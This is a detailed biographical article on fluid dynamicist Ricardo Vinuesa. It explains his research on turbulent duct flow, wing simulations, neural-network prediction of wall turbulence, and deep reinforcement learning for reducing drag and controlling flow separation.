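# Ricardo Vinuesa: a career in fluid mechanics, artificial intelligence and sustainability research

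## Education, posts and honours

Ricardo Vinuesa is a Spanish engineer who studies turbulent flow with supercomputer simulations and machine learning. He is an associate professor of aerospace engineering at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. He moved there in 2025 after eleven years at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, according to *Ricardo Vinuesa*, the CV on his research group's website. His Wikipedia article and an old KTH staff page, also titled *Ricardo Vinuesa*, are out of date and still list him as an associate professor in Stockholm.

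His best-known work outside engineering is a 2020 study he co-led on how artificial intelligence could help or hinder the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). United Nations members adopted these 17 goals, which are divided into 169 targets, in 2015 to meet by 2030.

### Terms from fluid mechanics and machine learning

Turbulence is irregular, swirling fluid motion with eddies of many sizes. Vinuesa works mainly on wall-bounded turbulence, which occurs in flow along a solid surface such as a wing or the wall of a pipe or channel. Fluid touching the surface does not move relative to it, and the thin region of fluid that the surface slows is called the boundary layer. The practical reason for studying this turbulence is drag, a large part of which comes from velocity fluctuations in the boundary layer, according to *Does turbulent duct flow ever become two dimensional*, the Argonne Leadership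 Computing Facility's summary of a US supercomputing project.

The Reynolds number is speed times length divided by kinematic viscosity, or Re = UL/ν. The higher it is, the wider the range of eddy sizes in a turbulent flow. Air moving at 1.7 metres a second through a duct 5 centimetres high has a Reynolds number of about 2,800, using half the duct's height as the length. For the wing of a cruising airliner, the number is in the tens of millions.

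The equations of fluid motion are well established, but solving them for a turbulent flow takes enormous computing power. A direct numerical simulation (DNS) resolves every eddy without a turbulence model. The computing power it needs rises steeply with the Reynolds number, because the smallest eddies shrink and the grid has to become finer. Large-eddy simulation (LES) needs less computing power because it resolves only the large eddies. It models the small ones, so its accuracy depends partly on the model.

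Vinuesa applies deep reinforcement learning to flow control, which means changing a flow on purpose, for example by blowing or suction at a wall, usually to reduce drag. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers fitted to example data, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. He combines this technique with explainable AI, a set of methods that show which parts of the input drove a model's output. In MICDE's *Ricardo Vinuesa*, his profile at Michigan's institute for computational science, he describes putting explainable AI methods inside the control loop to find out which flow structures matter and to make the control strategy understandable.

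### Valencia and Chicago

Vinuesa, who took up machine learning late in his career, studied mechanical engineering at the Polytechnic University of Valencia from 2004 to 2009. In 2008 he began a master's degree at the Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT) in Chicago, finished it in 2009 and stayed for a doctorate, which he completed in 2013. Hassan Nagib, a professor in IIT's department of mechanical, materials and aerospace engineering, supervised both degrees. *Gaining Opportunity Through Research*, an IIT alumni profile, describes the work as an effort to combine experiments with numerical simulations, with the distant goal of designing new aircraft.

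Vinuesa (2025), in *List of Publications*, gives the title of his master's thesis as "Computations of turbulent boundary layers subjected to various localized pressure gradients". His 397-page doctoral thesis added experiments, covering "synergetic computational and experimental studies". During the doctorate he was also one of 15 authors, from several of the leading groups in the field, of a 2013 paper on measuring velocity accurately with Pitot tubes. These small pressure probes are a standard instrument in boundary-layer research.

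### How wide a duct must be

Vinuesa's doctorate mainly concerned the laboratory convention of treating the flow at the centre of a wide duct as two-dimensional. Theorists of wall-bounded turbulence like to work with a channel, in which fluid flows between two parallel plates of unlimited width. The mean flow is two-dimensional because it does not change from side to side. A simulation can imitate the unlimited width by being periodic in the sideways direction, so that fluid leaving one side of the computational box re-enters through the other. A real channel, however, is a flat duct with side walls. For decades experimenters accepted the flow at its centre as two-dimensional if the duct's aspect ratio, its width divided by its height, was somewhere between 5 and 12. Vinuesa's contribution to a workshop in New Hampshire in November 2013 was titled "The myth of laboratory two-dimensional wall-bounded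 turbulent flows".

Side walls disturb the flow in the middle of a duct in two opposing ways. *Secondary flow in turbulent ducts with increasing aspect ratio* (Vinuesa, Schlatter and Nagib, 2018) gives the clearest account. First, a boundary layer grows on each side wall and slows the fluid there. The core of the flow speeds up to compensate, which raises the friction at the centre of the top and bottom walls. Second, turbulence near each corner fluctuates unequally in the vertical and sideways directions, which drives a slow circulation across the duct, called the secondary flow, with two counter-rotating vortices in each corner. Its speed is only 2 to 3% of the average speed along the duct, but it carries slow fluid away from the centre of the top and bottom walls and so lowers the friction there. The net error depends on the aspect ratio and the Reynolds number, which makes it hard to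 correct for afterwards.

In Chicago the group measured friction in a duct with adjustable geometry, by two methods. One was oil-film interferometry. The experimenter puts a thin film of oil on the wall, the flow thins it, and interference fringes in reflected light show how fast. The result is the friction at that spot. The other method infers friction from the drop in pressure along the duct, and a force balance shows where it can go wrong. Suppose the duct has width W and height H, and the pressure falls by G per metre. On each metre of duct the pressure force, GWH, has to balance the friction on all four walls, which is 2(W + H) times the average wall friction τ. With A for the aspect ratio W/H, this gives

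τ = (GH/2) × A/(A + 1).

An experimenter who treats the duct as an infinitely wide channel leaves out the last factor and overestimates the average by 20% at an aspect ratio of 5, about 8% at 12, and about 4% at 24.

The measurements agreed with this in direction. At a meeting of the American Physical Society in November 2012, Nagib, Vinuesa and colleagues presented *New insight on flow development and two-dimensionality of turbulent channel flows*. They reported that the pressure method gave higher friction than the oil film did and missed the way the oil-film values changed with aspect ratio. They covered friction Reynolds numbers from 200 to 800. (The friction Reynolds number, Re_τ, uses the square root of wall friction divided by density as its speed and half the duct height as its length.) They also found that the flow needs about 200 duct heights to stop changing along its length, or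 10 metres in a duct 5 centimetres high, compared with the 100 to 150 duct heights given in earlier literature. The full paper, published in *Experiments in Fluids* in 2014, proposed keeping the word "channel" for the periodic simulation and calling the laboratory flow a "duct", since the simulation could not reproduce the flow in even a wide experimental facility.

Friction measurements at the wall do not show how the fluid moves in the interior, so the group also used direct numerical simulation (DNS), which gives the whole velocity field but works only at the low end of the laboratory's Reynolds numbers. *Aspect ratio effects in turbulent duct flows studied with DNS*, a talk at the same 2012 meeting, covered a square duct and one three times as wide as high. *Aspect ratio effects in turbulent duct flows studied through direct numerical simulation* (Vinuesa, Noorani and colleagues, 2014),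 published in the *Journal of Turbulence*, extended the series to an aspect ratio of 7, with grids of 28 to 145 million points. The co-authors included Philipp Schlatter of KTH and Paul Fischer, the lead developer of the simulation code, Nek5000.

The team designed the simulations to isolate the effect of the duct's width. Each box was 25 half-heights long and periodic along the flow, so it had no inlet and the team did not have to worry about whether the flow had developed far enough. For each new width, they adjusted the pressure gradient to keep the Reynolds number at the centre of the duct the same. A temporary force near the start of each run made the smooth initial flow turbulent. The results agreed well with the measurements from Chicago and showed a previously unreported array of vortices along the whole of the top and bottom walls.

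To deal with this effect, the group first advised experimenters to build much wider ducts, with an aspect ratio of at least 24. Vinuesa, Schlatter and Nagib (2015), in *On minimum aspect ratio for duct flow facilities*, admit that this surprised some of their colleagues. They looked for support outside their own field and found it in hydraulics and civil engineering, where researchers had documented the effect in the 1980s. Such a duct is also expensive and extremely hard to build for high Reynolds numbers, because it must be long enough for the flow to develop and large enough for probes to resolve the turbulence.

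Three years later the same three authors lowered the figure to 10. They based it on long-time averages of the flow around the centre of the duct, from simulations with aspect ratios up to 14.4. The widest duct used a grid of 257 million points. A secondary flow is a small mean motion hidden by large fluctuations, so it appears only after long averaging. Vinuesa and colleagues found in 2018 that this takes around 3,000 time units, where one unit is the time the flow needs to travel one half-height. After that much averaging, the secondary flow extended about 5 half-heights from each side wall in ducts wide enough to hold it. Some circulation remained further in, but its kinetic energy fell in proportion to 1/t as the averaging time t grew. Pure noise behaves the same way, because the average of a random velocity with zero mean shrinks as 1/√t and its energy, which is proportional to the square,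 shrinks as 1/t. The residual circulation in a periodic channel, which has no side walls to drive a secondary flow, decayed at the same rate.

The recommendation follows from geometry. A duct of aspect ratio A extends A half-heights to either side of its centre. At an aspect ratio of 5, the corner vortices from both sides reach the centre. At 7, they leave a clear but narrow strip of 2 half-heights on each side of the centre. The simulated turbulence at the centre already matched the periodic channel to within about 1% at this ratio. At 10, the strip is 5 half-heights on each side, more than the 3 that a well-designed channel simulation covers.

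The figure of 10 is an extrapolation for most real facilities, because all the ducts with aspect ratios above 3 in the 2018 series had a friction Reynolds number of about 180, below the whole range of the Chicago measurements. Checking it at higher Reynolds numbers is difficult because the simulations need much more computation. For a square duct, doubling the Reynolds number increased the grid from 27 to 122 million points. However, older experiments by Rhodes and Knight, on ducts with aspect ratios up to 50, also led to a minimum of 10. This makes 10 better supported than the earlier figure of 24, which looks overcautious.

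Researchers still use the duct simulations. *Low-dimensional Galerkin projection models for predicting turbulent secondary mean flow* (2026), on the same corner vortices, cites four of Vinuesa's papers on the subject. The simulations are also relevant to industrial design, because standard engineering codes, which model all the turbulence, generally fail to predict this kind of secondary flow.

### Madrid, Stockholm and Ann Arbor

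After his doctorate, Vinuesa left academia for a year and worked as a research and development engineer in Madrid in 2013 and 2014. His CV lists the employer as "Aries, Altair-Airbus". He then became a postdoctoral researcher at KTH, the university of Schlatter, his co-author on the duct simulations. The Swedish Research Council awarded him a grant in 2015. KTH made him an assistant professor in 2017 and an associate professor in 2020. Also in 2020, he became a docent in fluid mechanics, a Swedish academic title that certifies research and teaching experience beyond the doctorate.

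As his interests widened, he also became vice director of the KTH Digitalization Platform (2020 to 2024) and lead faculty at the KTH Climate Action Centre (2022 to 2025), a post he gave up when he moved to Michigan. Both roles were closer to his work on AI and sustainability than to fluid mechanics. He has kept working with Nagib throughout, and they published together on boundary layers and channel turbulence as recently as 2024.

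### Honours and citations

Vinuesa won his first large prize in 2020, from the Göran Gustafsson Foundation. KTH's *Dr. Ricardo Vinuesa winner of Göran Gustafssons prize for young researchers, 2020* (2020) puts it at 750,000 Swedish kronor. The foundation gives the prize each year to two researchers under 36 at KTH and two at Uppsala University. The Illinois Institute of Technology also named him its Outstanding Young Alumnus in 2020.

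In 2022 he won a Consolidator Grant from the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of investigator-led research, for a project on controlling turbulence with deep learning. The International Sustainable Aviation and Energy Research Society gave him its Young Scientist Award the same year.

In 2024, Vinuesa received two honours from within his own discipline. The International Symposium on Turbulence and Shear Flow Phenomena, where he has presented since 2013, gave him the Kasagi Award, and the journal *Measurement Science and Technology*, which had published three of his papers by then, named him an emerging leader in its field.

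The 2025 Harleman Lecture Award is Vinuesa's honour most directly tied to AI. The International Association for Hydro-Environment Engineering and Research (IAHR) runs the lectureship to commemorate Professor Donald Harleman's early contributions to engineering hydraulics. It covers AI in water science and engineering, along with ecohydraulics, and the recipient speaks at IAHR's world congress (IAHR, *Donald R. F. Harleman Lectureship*). IAHR chose Vinuesa for his work on explainable deep learning for flow control, according to KTH's *Assoc. Prof. Vinuesa elected as Keynote Speaker* (2025). The *Journal of Fluid Mechanics* also gave him its prize for outstanding reviewers in 2025. He is a member of the Young Academy of Science of Spain, according to his University of Michigan faculty profile, *Ricardo Vinuesa*. His CV lists no award from 2026.

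As of April 28, 2025, Google Scholar listed 11,466 citations of his work and an h-index of 52, meaning that 52 of his publications had at least 52 citations each. His publication list from the same date contains 182 journal articles and 87 conference papers. Most concern turbulence, but others cover heat loss from solar receiver tubes, crash-resistant aircraft fuel tanks, contact-tracing apps and the detection of sepsis in premature babies. Because the citation total covers several fields, it is a poor measure of his standing in any one of them.

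## From simulating wings to predicting turbulence with neural networks

At KTH, Vinuesa moved from ducts to wings. He worked mainly with Schlatter, his collaborator on the duct research, and two other KTH fluid dynamicists, Dan Henningson and Ardeshir Hanifi. The long-term aim, according to the Swedish e-Science Research Centre (SeRC) project page *virtual wind tunnel*, was for simulations to replace some real wind-tunnel tests and yield far more data.

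### The NACA 4412 wing

The group chose the NACA 4412, an asymmetric wing profile that experimenters have studied since the 1930s. A wing's Reynolds number is usually based on its chord, the distance from the leading to the trailing edge. According to *Assessment of turbulent boundary layers on a NACA4412 wing section* (2018), earlier simulations had reached chord Reynolds numbers of 50,000 to 100,000 and had concentrated on other features of the flow. Hosseini, Vinuesa and colleagues reached 400,000 in *Direct numerical simulation of the flow around a wing section* (2016), equivalent to a 20-centimetre chord in air moving at about 30 metres a second. The DNS needed around 3.2 billion grid points, more than twelve times as many as the widest duct. The wing met the flow at an angle of 5 degrees, and a small artificial force at 10% of the chord made the boundary layer turbulent on both sides.

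A wing is harder to understand than a duct because the pressure changes along its surface. Over most of the upper side the pressure rises towards the trailing edge, so the air moves against an increasing resistance. Fluid dynamicists call this an adverse pressure gradient and measure its strength with the Clauser parameter,

β = (δ\*/τ) × dP/dx,

where dP/dx is the rise in pressure per metre, τ is the wall friction and δ\* is the displacement thickness, the distance by which the slowed fluid pushes the outer flow away from the surface. On the upper side of the simulated wing, β went from about 0 to about 85. On the lower side it stayed between 0 and −0.25.

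The rising pressure slowed and thickened the boundary layer, reduced the friction and made the turbulence stronger. In a boundary layer without a pressure gradient at this Reynolds number, the energy of the fluctuations has a single peak close to the wall. In the simulation, that peak grew with the pressure gradient, and a second one appeared in the outer part of the layer, where large eddies were gaining energy.

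Large eddies also gain energy when the Reynolds number rises, so one simulation could not separate the two causes. Vinuesa, Negi and colleagues therefore simulated the same wing at four chord Reynolds numbers, from 100,000 to 1,000,000, in *Turbulent boundary layers around wing sections up to Rec = 1,000,000* (2018). The NACA 4412 suits this test because its pressure distribution hardly changes with the Reynolds number at moderate angles of attack. This matters because a boundary layer depends on the upstream pressure as well as the local pressure.

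These runs used large-eddy simulation (LES) with a fine grid. At the one location the team checked, the grid resolved about 90% of the energy loss and the model supplied the other 10%. At a Reynolds number of 400,000, the LES used 463 million points, about a seventh as many as the DNS. At 1,000,000 it used 2.28 billion, even with grid spacing 1.5 times as coarse in each direction. The finer spacing would have required about 3.4 times as many points. The team tested the coarser grid against the DNS at 400,000 and found excellent agreement in the mean flow, with small errors in some of the fluctuations. The simulations ran on 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 processor cores, on the Beskow machine at KTH and MareNostrum in Barcelona.

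The rising pressure had a greater effect at low Reynolds numbers. Under nearly the same pressure history, the low-Reynolds-number boundary layers had stronger outward flow and, relative to the speed of the outer stream, stronger fluctuations. A designer who extrapolated from a small, slow wing would therefore overestimate the effect of rising pressure on a large, fast one. The lift-to-drag ratio rose from 34.4 at a Reynolds number of 100,000 to 63.7 at 1,000,000, mostly because the drag coefficient fell from 0.0242 to 0.0143. Even the highest Reynolds number simulated is well below that of a cruising airliner.

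The flow around the wing remains one of the group's standard cases. Vinuesa lists a 2024 simulation study of the profile at high angles of attack and a 2025 paper with wind-tunnel measurements of its boundary layers.

### Forecasting a nine-equation model

A simulation records the velocity throughout the flow together with the friction and pressure at the surface. Those records can serve as training data for a neural network, which needs many inputs paired with correct answers. Vinuesa's group had plenty of such data but little background in machine learning. Hossein Azizpour, of KTH's Division of Robotics, Perception and Learning, supplied it, and he co-wrote both of the studies described below. (He was also a co-author of the 2020 study on AI and the SDGs.)

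The first study avoided full simulations. Srinivasan, Guastoni and colleagues (2019), in *Predictions of turbulent shear flows using deep neural networks*, used a model that Moehlis, Faisst and Eckhardt had published in 2004. It describes the flow between two parallel walls as a sum of nine fixed patterns:

u(x, t) = a₁(t)u₁(x) + a₂(t)u₂(x) + … + a₉(t)u₉(x).

One pattern represents the basic flow. Others represent long vortices aligned with the flow, the streaks of fast and slow fluid that these vortices create by moving fluid towards and away from the walls, and the sideways waviness that makes the streaks unstable. Real turbulence near a wall goes through the same cycle of vortices, streaks and instability. Because the patterns are fixed, nine amplitudes, a₁ to a₉, describe the whole flow at any moment. They obey nine ordinary differential equations, which a standard workstation can solve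 thousands of times.

The team generated over 10,000 series, each 4,000 time units long with one sample per unit. They varied the starting value of one amplitude at random and discarded any series that settled into a steady or repeating state. A network then predicted the next nine amplitudes from the recent ones, and used its own predictions as input to continue to the end of the series.

They compared two kinds of network. A multilayer perceptron, the most basic kind, passes its input through successive layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. It has no built-in treatment of time, and it needed the last 500 values of each amplitude, or 4,500 numbers, to reproduce even its own training data acceptably. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which is designed for sequences, needed only the last 10 values of each amplitude. It carries an internal state from one step to the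 next, and adjustable gates control how much of that state it keeps.

The LSTM was clearly more accurate. When both types of network were trained on 1,000 series, the best perceptron had an error of 3.21% in the mean velocity and 18.61% in the streamwise fluctuations, compared with 0.83% and 3.44% for the LSTM. Training the LSTM on 10,000 series reduced its errors to 0.45% and 2.49%. In a test with 100 training series, however, giving the LSTM 25 past values as input instead of 10 increased its error in the fluctuations from 14.73% to 18.28%.

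Those percentages are averages over 500 new series. For a single series, the LSTM's prediction of the first amplitude was off by 13.08%, because the model is chaotic. Two nearly identical states of the flow separate in proportion to exp(λt), and Srinivasan and colleagues measured λ as 0.0296 in the equations. An initial error of one millionth, which is about the accuracy of the network, therefore grows to order one in ln(10⁶)/0.0296, or about 470 time units. No network of that accuracy could follow a particular series for all 4,000 time units, but it can produce a flow with the right statistics. The LSTM's own λ was 0.0264, so nearby states separated in its predictions at nearly the same rate as in the equations.

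The network had no practical advantage on this problem. After about 70 hours of training, it took 12 minutes to produce 500 series, while solving the nine equations directly took 6 minutes. The study was a feasibility test for cases where no such equations are available, such as modelling the effect of the small eddies that an LES leaves out.

It also relied on nine patterns fixed in advance, whereas a real flow has no such predefined list. The group has worked on this since. In 2021 Eivazi and colleagues, including Vinuesa and Azizpour, tested a method based on Koopman theory, which describes nonlinear motion with linear equations in a larger set of variables. They found that it needed less training time and data than the LSTM on the same model. A 2022 paper addressed forecasting in turbulent channels. By 2024 the group was combining autoencoders, which learn a compact set of patterns from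 data, with transformers, which predict how those patterns evolve. Transformers are the type of network used in today's language models.

### From the wall to the flow above it

The second study examined a spatial problem, namely how much of a turbulent flow can be reconstructed from measurements at the surface. A system that controls turbulence needs to know the current state of the flow, but a probe in the stream disturbs it, and the practical place for sensors on a wing or a pipe is the surface.

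Guastoni, Encinar and colleagues first tried this for the streamwise velocity alone in *Prediction of wall-bounded turbulence from wall quantities using convolutional neural networks* (2019). Guastoni, Güemes and colleagues worked with researchers at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid to extend it to all three velocity components and a higher Reynolds number in *Convolutional-network models to predict wall-bounded turbulence from wall quantities* (2021).

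Their data came from DNS of an open channel, which has a wall at the bottom and none at the top. The friction Reynolds numbers, here based on the full depth of the channel, were 180 and 550. The researchers trained a separate network for each height above the wall. Its input was three maps of the wall at one instant: friction along the flow, friction across it, and pressure. Its output was three maps of the velocity fluctuations at that height, one for each direction.

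A convolutional network treats these maps as images. Its first layer slides small grids of adjustable weights, 5 points by 5, over the three input maps and combines the local values at each position. Five more layers do the same to the output of the layer before, using 3-by-3 grids. The weights are the same everywhere on the map, which suits a flow whose statistics do not change from place to place and keeps the number of weights small. Each layer widens the area that can influence a result, so every output point depends on 15 by 15 input points. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted velocities and those in the DNS. The team used 50,400 sets of maps at the lower Reynolds number and 19,920 at the higher one, and tested the networks on more than 3,000 from separate simulations.

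They built a second version, FCN-POD, which divides the output map into tiles and predicts the strength of a set of standard flow patterns in each tile. The patterns come from proper orthogonal decomposition (POD), which ranks patterns by their energy. For comparison, they used extended POD, a linear method.

Heights in this field are in wall units, y⁺ = yu/ν, where u is the same speed as in the friction Reynolds number. In a channel 5 centimetres deep at a friction Reynolds number of 550, a y⁺ of 15 is 1.4 millimetres above the wall and 100 is 9 millimetres. The 2020 preprint of the same title gives these errors in the strength of the streamwise fluctuations:

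| Method | Friction Reynolds number | y⁺ = 15 | y⁺ = 30 | y⁺ = 50 | y⁺ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct network | 180 | 1.2% | 6.8% | 21.5% | 50.8% |
| Direct network | 550 | 1.0% | 8.1% | 15.3% | 33.1% |
| FCN-POD | 180 | 4.7% | 10.7% | 20.2% | 35.5% |
| FCN-POD | 550 | 7.5% | 15.5% | 20.8% | 26.8% |
| Linear method | 180 | 6.0% | 13.9% | 20.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear method | 550 | 49.7% | 48.5% | 47.6% | 46.5% |

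The direct network is very accurate close to the wall and remains accurate at the higher Reynolds number. At y⁺ = 100, it finds only the regions with the strongest fluctuations. Eddies at that height have a weaker effect on the wall, and many are larger than the patch of wall from which the network takes its input. When the input does not determine the flow, a network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict something close to the average of the possible flows, so the fluctuations it predicts are too weak.

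The table shows the linear method ahead at y⁺ = 100 in the lower-Reynolds-number case, but it compares only the average strength of the fluctuations, and a map can have the right strength in the wrong places. Point by point, both networks had lower errors than the linear method at that Reynolds number. The table is also weak evidence that the direct network improves with Reynolds number far from the wall, because y⁺ = 100 is 56% of the way up the channel at a Reynolds number of 180 but only 18% at 550.

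Accuracy near the wall is most useful for control, because that is where the streaks and vortices that a controller would try to weaken are found. A trained network also takes little compute to run and may be fast enough to work in real time. The group has since moved on to control, using reinforcement learning and explainable AI.

The test gave the network more data than the sensors on any real wing supply. Even at the lower Reynolds number, the network received exact values at 192 by 192 points for each of its three inputs. The group addressed this problem in another 2021 paper, by Güemes and colleagues, which reconstructed velocity fields in a turbulent channel from very coarse wall measurements.

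### Flows unlike the training data

The main weakness of these networks is that they work best on the flow they were trained on, at the same Reynolds number. The team trained the networks that did well at 550 on data from 550, so those results are not evidence that the networks work as well at other Reynolds numbers. Airliners fly at far higher Reynolds numbers, where generating training data by DNS would take too much computation.

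Guastoni and colleagues responded with transfer learning, starting the training at 550 from the weights of the network trained at 180 instead of from random values. Up to y⁺ = 50, this worked about as well as full training, with only half or even a quarter of the data from 550. At y⁺ = 100 it failed. With half the data, the network stopped improving early, and with a quarter, it fitted the training examples but did poorly on new ones. They ran each case only once. Transfer learning therefore reduces the data needed to learn a new flow, but it still requires some data from that flow, and a threefold increase in Reynolds number is small compared with the increase needed to reach aircraft conditions.

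Another approach is to build in physical laws, which hold for every flow. Srinivasan and colleagues had already suggested this in 2019. In a physics-informed neural network, the training penalises any output that violates the equations of motion, so the network depends less on examples. From 2022 the group applied such networks to the averaged equations that engineers use and to laboratory measurements. Adding physical knowledge does not always help. Turbulent structures lean downstream, by about 11 degrees in the open channel at 180. Guastoni and colleagues tried shifting the output maps to allow for this tilt, but the predictions got much worse, possibly because structures of different sizes lean at different angles.

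The group has also applied the method to new flows and new tasks. *Predicting the wall-shear stress and wall pressure through convolutional neural networks* (Balasubramanian, Guastoni and colleagues, 2023) reverses the problem by using the velocities at y⁺ = 50 to predict the fluctuations in friction and pressure at the wall. The error in the strength of these fluctuations was around 10% at both Reynolds numbers. An LES could use such a network in place of the fine grid near the wall, which accounts for much of the computation. In 2024 the group moved from flat maps to three-dimensional estimates of the flow. Of two papers from 2025, one predicts velocities in boundary layers from the heat flux at the wall, and the other covers a fluid containing polymers, for which the network also predicts the stresses that the polymers cause. These papers widen the range of flows on which the method works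 after suitable training, which is different from having a single network that works on flows it wasn't trained on.

In 2022, Vinuesa and Steven Brunton, a specialist in data-driven modelling at the University of Washington, reviewed the wider field in *Enhancing computational fluid dynamics with machine learning*, which made the cover of *Nature Computational Science*. They saw the most promise in speeding up DNS, improving turbulence models and building compact models of complicated flows. In the first two, a conventional solver still enforces the equations of motion and the network supplies only part of the calculation. This limits the damage when the network is applied to an unfamiliar flow, although a poor turbulence model can still spoil a simulation.

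## Controlling and explaining turbulence with AI

Vinuesa's largest grant pays for research on reducing aircraft drag by controlling the turbulence on wings. The European Research Council announced the project, DEEPCONTROL, in March 2022, with about €2 million over five years. It combined his group's existing wing simulations and prediction networks with deep reinforcement learning. Research on explaining the networks' predictions developed alongside the project, and he continued it after moving to Michigan.

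### The DEEPCONTROL project

CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, describes the project's plan in *Discovering novel control strategies for turbulent wings through deep reinforcement learning*. The group simulates wings at high Reynolds numbers. Neural networks then reconstruct the velocity above the wing from a few sensors on its surface, and a reinforcement-learning controller uses that information to change the flow. The group also plans to use the technique to find better shapes for winglets, the upturned tips of wings. Wind-tunnel experiments at KTH would test whether the system works in real time. The project aims to reduce fuel use in aviation, which produces about 3% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, according to CORDIS.

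The project's own report covers April 2022 to September 2024. By the end of that period, the group had simulated the NACA 4412 wing at a Reynolds number above one million and at angles up to 14 degrees, steep enough for the flow to detach from the surface. It had also simulated a NACA 0012 wing with a rounded tip at a Reynolds number of 200,000. Reinforcement learning had beaten conventional control in simulations of a channel, a region of detached flow, the wake of a cylinder, and a layer of fluid heated from below. The report mentions "very promising results" on wings but gives no figures. The experimental work had only reached the design stage.

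The public record shows no change of host after Vinuesa left KTH. CORDIS still lists the host institution's address as Stockholm and places the wind-tunnel tests at KTH. But its results report covers only the period before the move, so it is unclear how the remaining work is divided between Stockholm and Ann Arbor.

### Learning to reduce drag in a channel

*Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows* (Guastoni, Rabault and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest example of the control method. Vinuesa had the idea for the study. Luca Guastoni, who had built the group's neural networks for predicting the flow from measurements at the wall, wrote the software that connected the learning program to the simulation and ran the training.

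Turbulence raises friction at a wall mainly through two motions. In a sweep, fast fluid moves towards the wall. In an ejection, slow fluid moves away from it. The standard way to weaken both is opposition control, which measures the vertical velocity v at a fixed height and applies the opposite velocity at the wall directly below:

v_wall = −α(v − ⟨v⟩).

Here ⟨v⟩ is the average over the whole plane, and α is usually 1. The wall blows where fluid is coming down and sucks where it is rising. Subtracting the average keeps the wall from adding or removing fluid overall.

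Guastoni and colleagues kept the blowing and suction but used a neural network to find the control rule. In direct numerical simulations of an open channel at a friction Reynolds number of 180, they placed a controller at each grid point on the wall, with 256 in the small channel used for training. All the controllers shared one small network, so data from each one improved the rule for all.

- **Input:** each controller received the streamwise and vertical velocity fluctuations directly above it, at y⁺ = 15.
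- **Action:** it set the speed of blowing or suction at its point on the wall, up to a limit equal to the friction velocity (the speed used in the friction Reynolds number). It chose a new value every 0.6 viscous time units, a unit based on viscosity and wall friction.
- **Reward:** every controller received the same number, the percentage by which friction over the whole wall had fallen compared with the uncontrolled flow.

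The learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, trains two networks together, an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates that action's long-term reward. The algorithm adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated reward. Random noise added to the actions makes the program try some it would not otherwise choose. The actor was tiny by the standards of modern AI, with a single layer of 8 nodes.

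The team trained the network in the small channel, which has room for only one slow streak, and then applied it without further training to a larger channel, where several streaks interact. This was possible because the rule uses only local information and is the same everywhere on the wall.

| Reduction compared with no control | Opposition control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Drag, small channel | 26% | 43% |
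| Drag, larger channel | 20% | 30% |
| Net energy, larger channel | 20% | 29% |

The last row subtracts the power needed for blowing and suction, which the team calculated as half the cube of the wall velocity. This power is tiny compared with the power lost to friction, although the formula leaves out losses in pumps, valves and sensors. Eliminating the turbulence would have cut the drag by 73.9%.

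These figures come from one of the best networks. Some training runs never produced a rule that reduced drag, and Guastoni and colleagues left those out of their averages. The baseline in the larger channel may also be a little weak, since earlier researchers had obtained about 24% with opposition control in a channel of the same size. The advantage over that figure is 6 percentage points instead of 10. Still, *Reinforcement Learning of Control Strategies for Reducing Skin Friction Drag* (2022), a separate study of a channel with two walls, supports the general result. It reports reductions of up to 37%, compared with 23% for opposition control.

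The learned rule also works differently from opposition control, which weakens as the fluctuations do and so lets them grow back in a cycle. The network often switched abruptly between full blowing and full suction. In the small channel, this produced a wave travelling along the flow that greatly weakened the streak. Drag rose sharply for a short time before it fell. Nothing in a rule that reacts only to the present flow would favour a temporary rise in drag for the sake of a later reduction.

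### Shrinking a separation bubble

Friction causes only part of the drag on a wing. On the upper side, where air moves against rising pressure, the flow near the surface can reverse and detach. If it reattaches downstream, it encloses a region of recirculating air called a separation bubble. Separation increases drag and, at high angles of attack, can lead to a stall.

Font, Alcántara-Ávila and colleagues applied the method to this problem in *Deep reinforcement learning for active flow control in a turbulent separation bubble* (2025). The team, which included Vinuesa and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's Oriol Lehmkuhl, used LES to simulate flow over a flat surface. They applied suction followed by blowing at the top of the computational box to create the pressure changes that a curved wing would produce.

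Three pairs of jets sat just upstream of the bubble. In each pair, one jet blew while the other sucked at the same rate. The controller's input was the streamwise velocity at 216 points in and around the bubble, and its reward rose as the area of reversed flow shrank. The team compared it with periodic control, in which the jet speeds follow a sine wave at a fixed frequency. Both methods had the same maximum jet speed, 30% of the outer stream's.

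Training on a fine grid would have taken too much computation, so the team trained the controller on a coarse one, which still took six days on eight graphics processors. On the coarse grid, reinforcement learning shrank the bubble by 25.3%, compared with 15.7% for periodic control. On the fine grid, which represents the flow better, the same controller shrank it by 9.0%, compared with 6.8% for periodic control. The controller still worked on a grid it wasn't trained on, but its lead fell from 9.6 percentage points to 2.2. Further training on the fine grid might recover some of that lead, though the team did not try it.

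The bubble's length was also much steadier under the learned control, with a standard deviation of 9.9 units on the fine grid, compared with 27.2 under periodic control. Part of this difference comes from the set-up, because the paired jets conserve mass at every instant, while the periodic jets do so only over a full cycle. Font and colleagues attribute some of the fluctuations to how their solver handles the temporary imbalance.

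The controller used each pair of jets to produce a long vortex aligned with the flow, which helped keep the air attached. Engineers have used small vanes and jets to make such vortices for decades. The network improved on this by adjusting the jets rapidly to keep the vortices going.

KTH announced the study under the headline *AI on aircraft can reduce risk of mid-air stalls and sudden drops* (2025), although the study involved no aircraft or physical wing.

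### From simulation to a real wing

The published tests on wing shapes used Reynolds numbers far below those of an airliner. Garcia, Miró and colleagues (2025) used 3,000 in *Deep-reinforcement-learning-based separation control in a two-dimensional airfoil*, and *Deep reinforcement learning for active flow control around a three-dimensional flow-separated wing* (2025) used 1,000. Vinuesa co-authored both papers. Guastoni and colleagues expect that a rule learned at one Reynolds number will need adjusting at another, because different mechanisms may cause the drag.

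Hardware is a further obstacle. In the larger channel, the jets were about 18 wall units apart along the flow and 9 across it. On an airliner at cruise, where a wall unit is roughly 5 thousandths of a millimetre, the same arrangement would put the jets less than a tenth of a millimetre apart, and each would have to change its speed more than a million times a second. A practical system would need to work with far fewer jets, each changing speed far less often.

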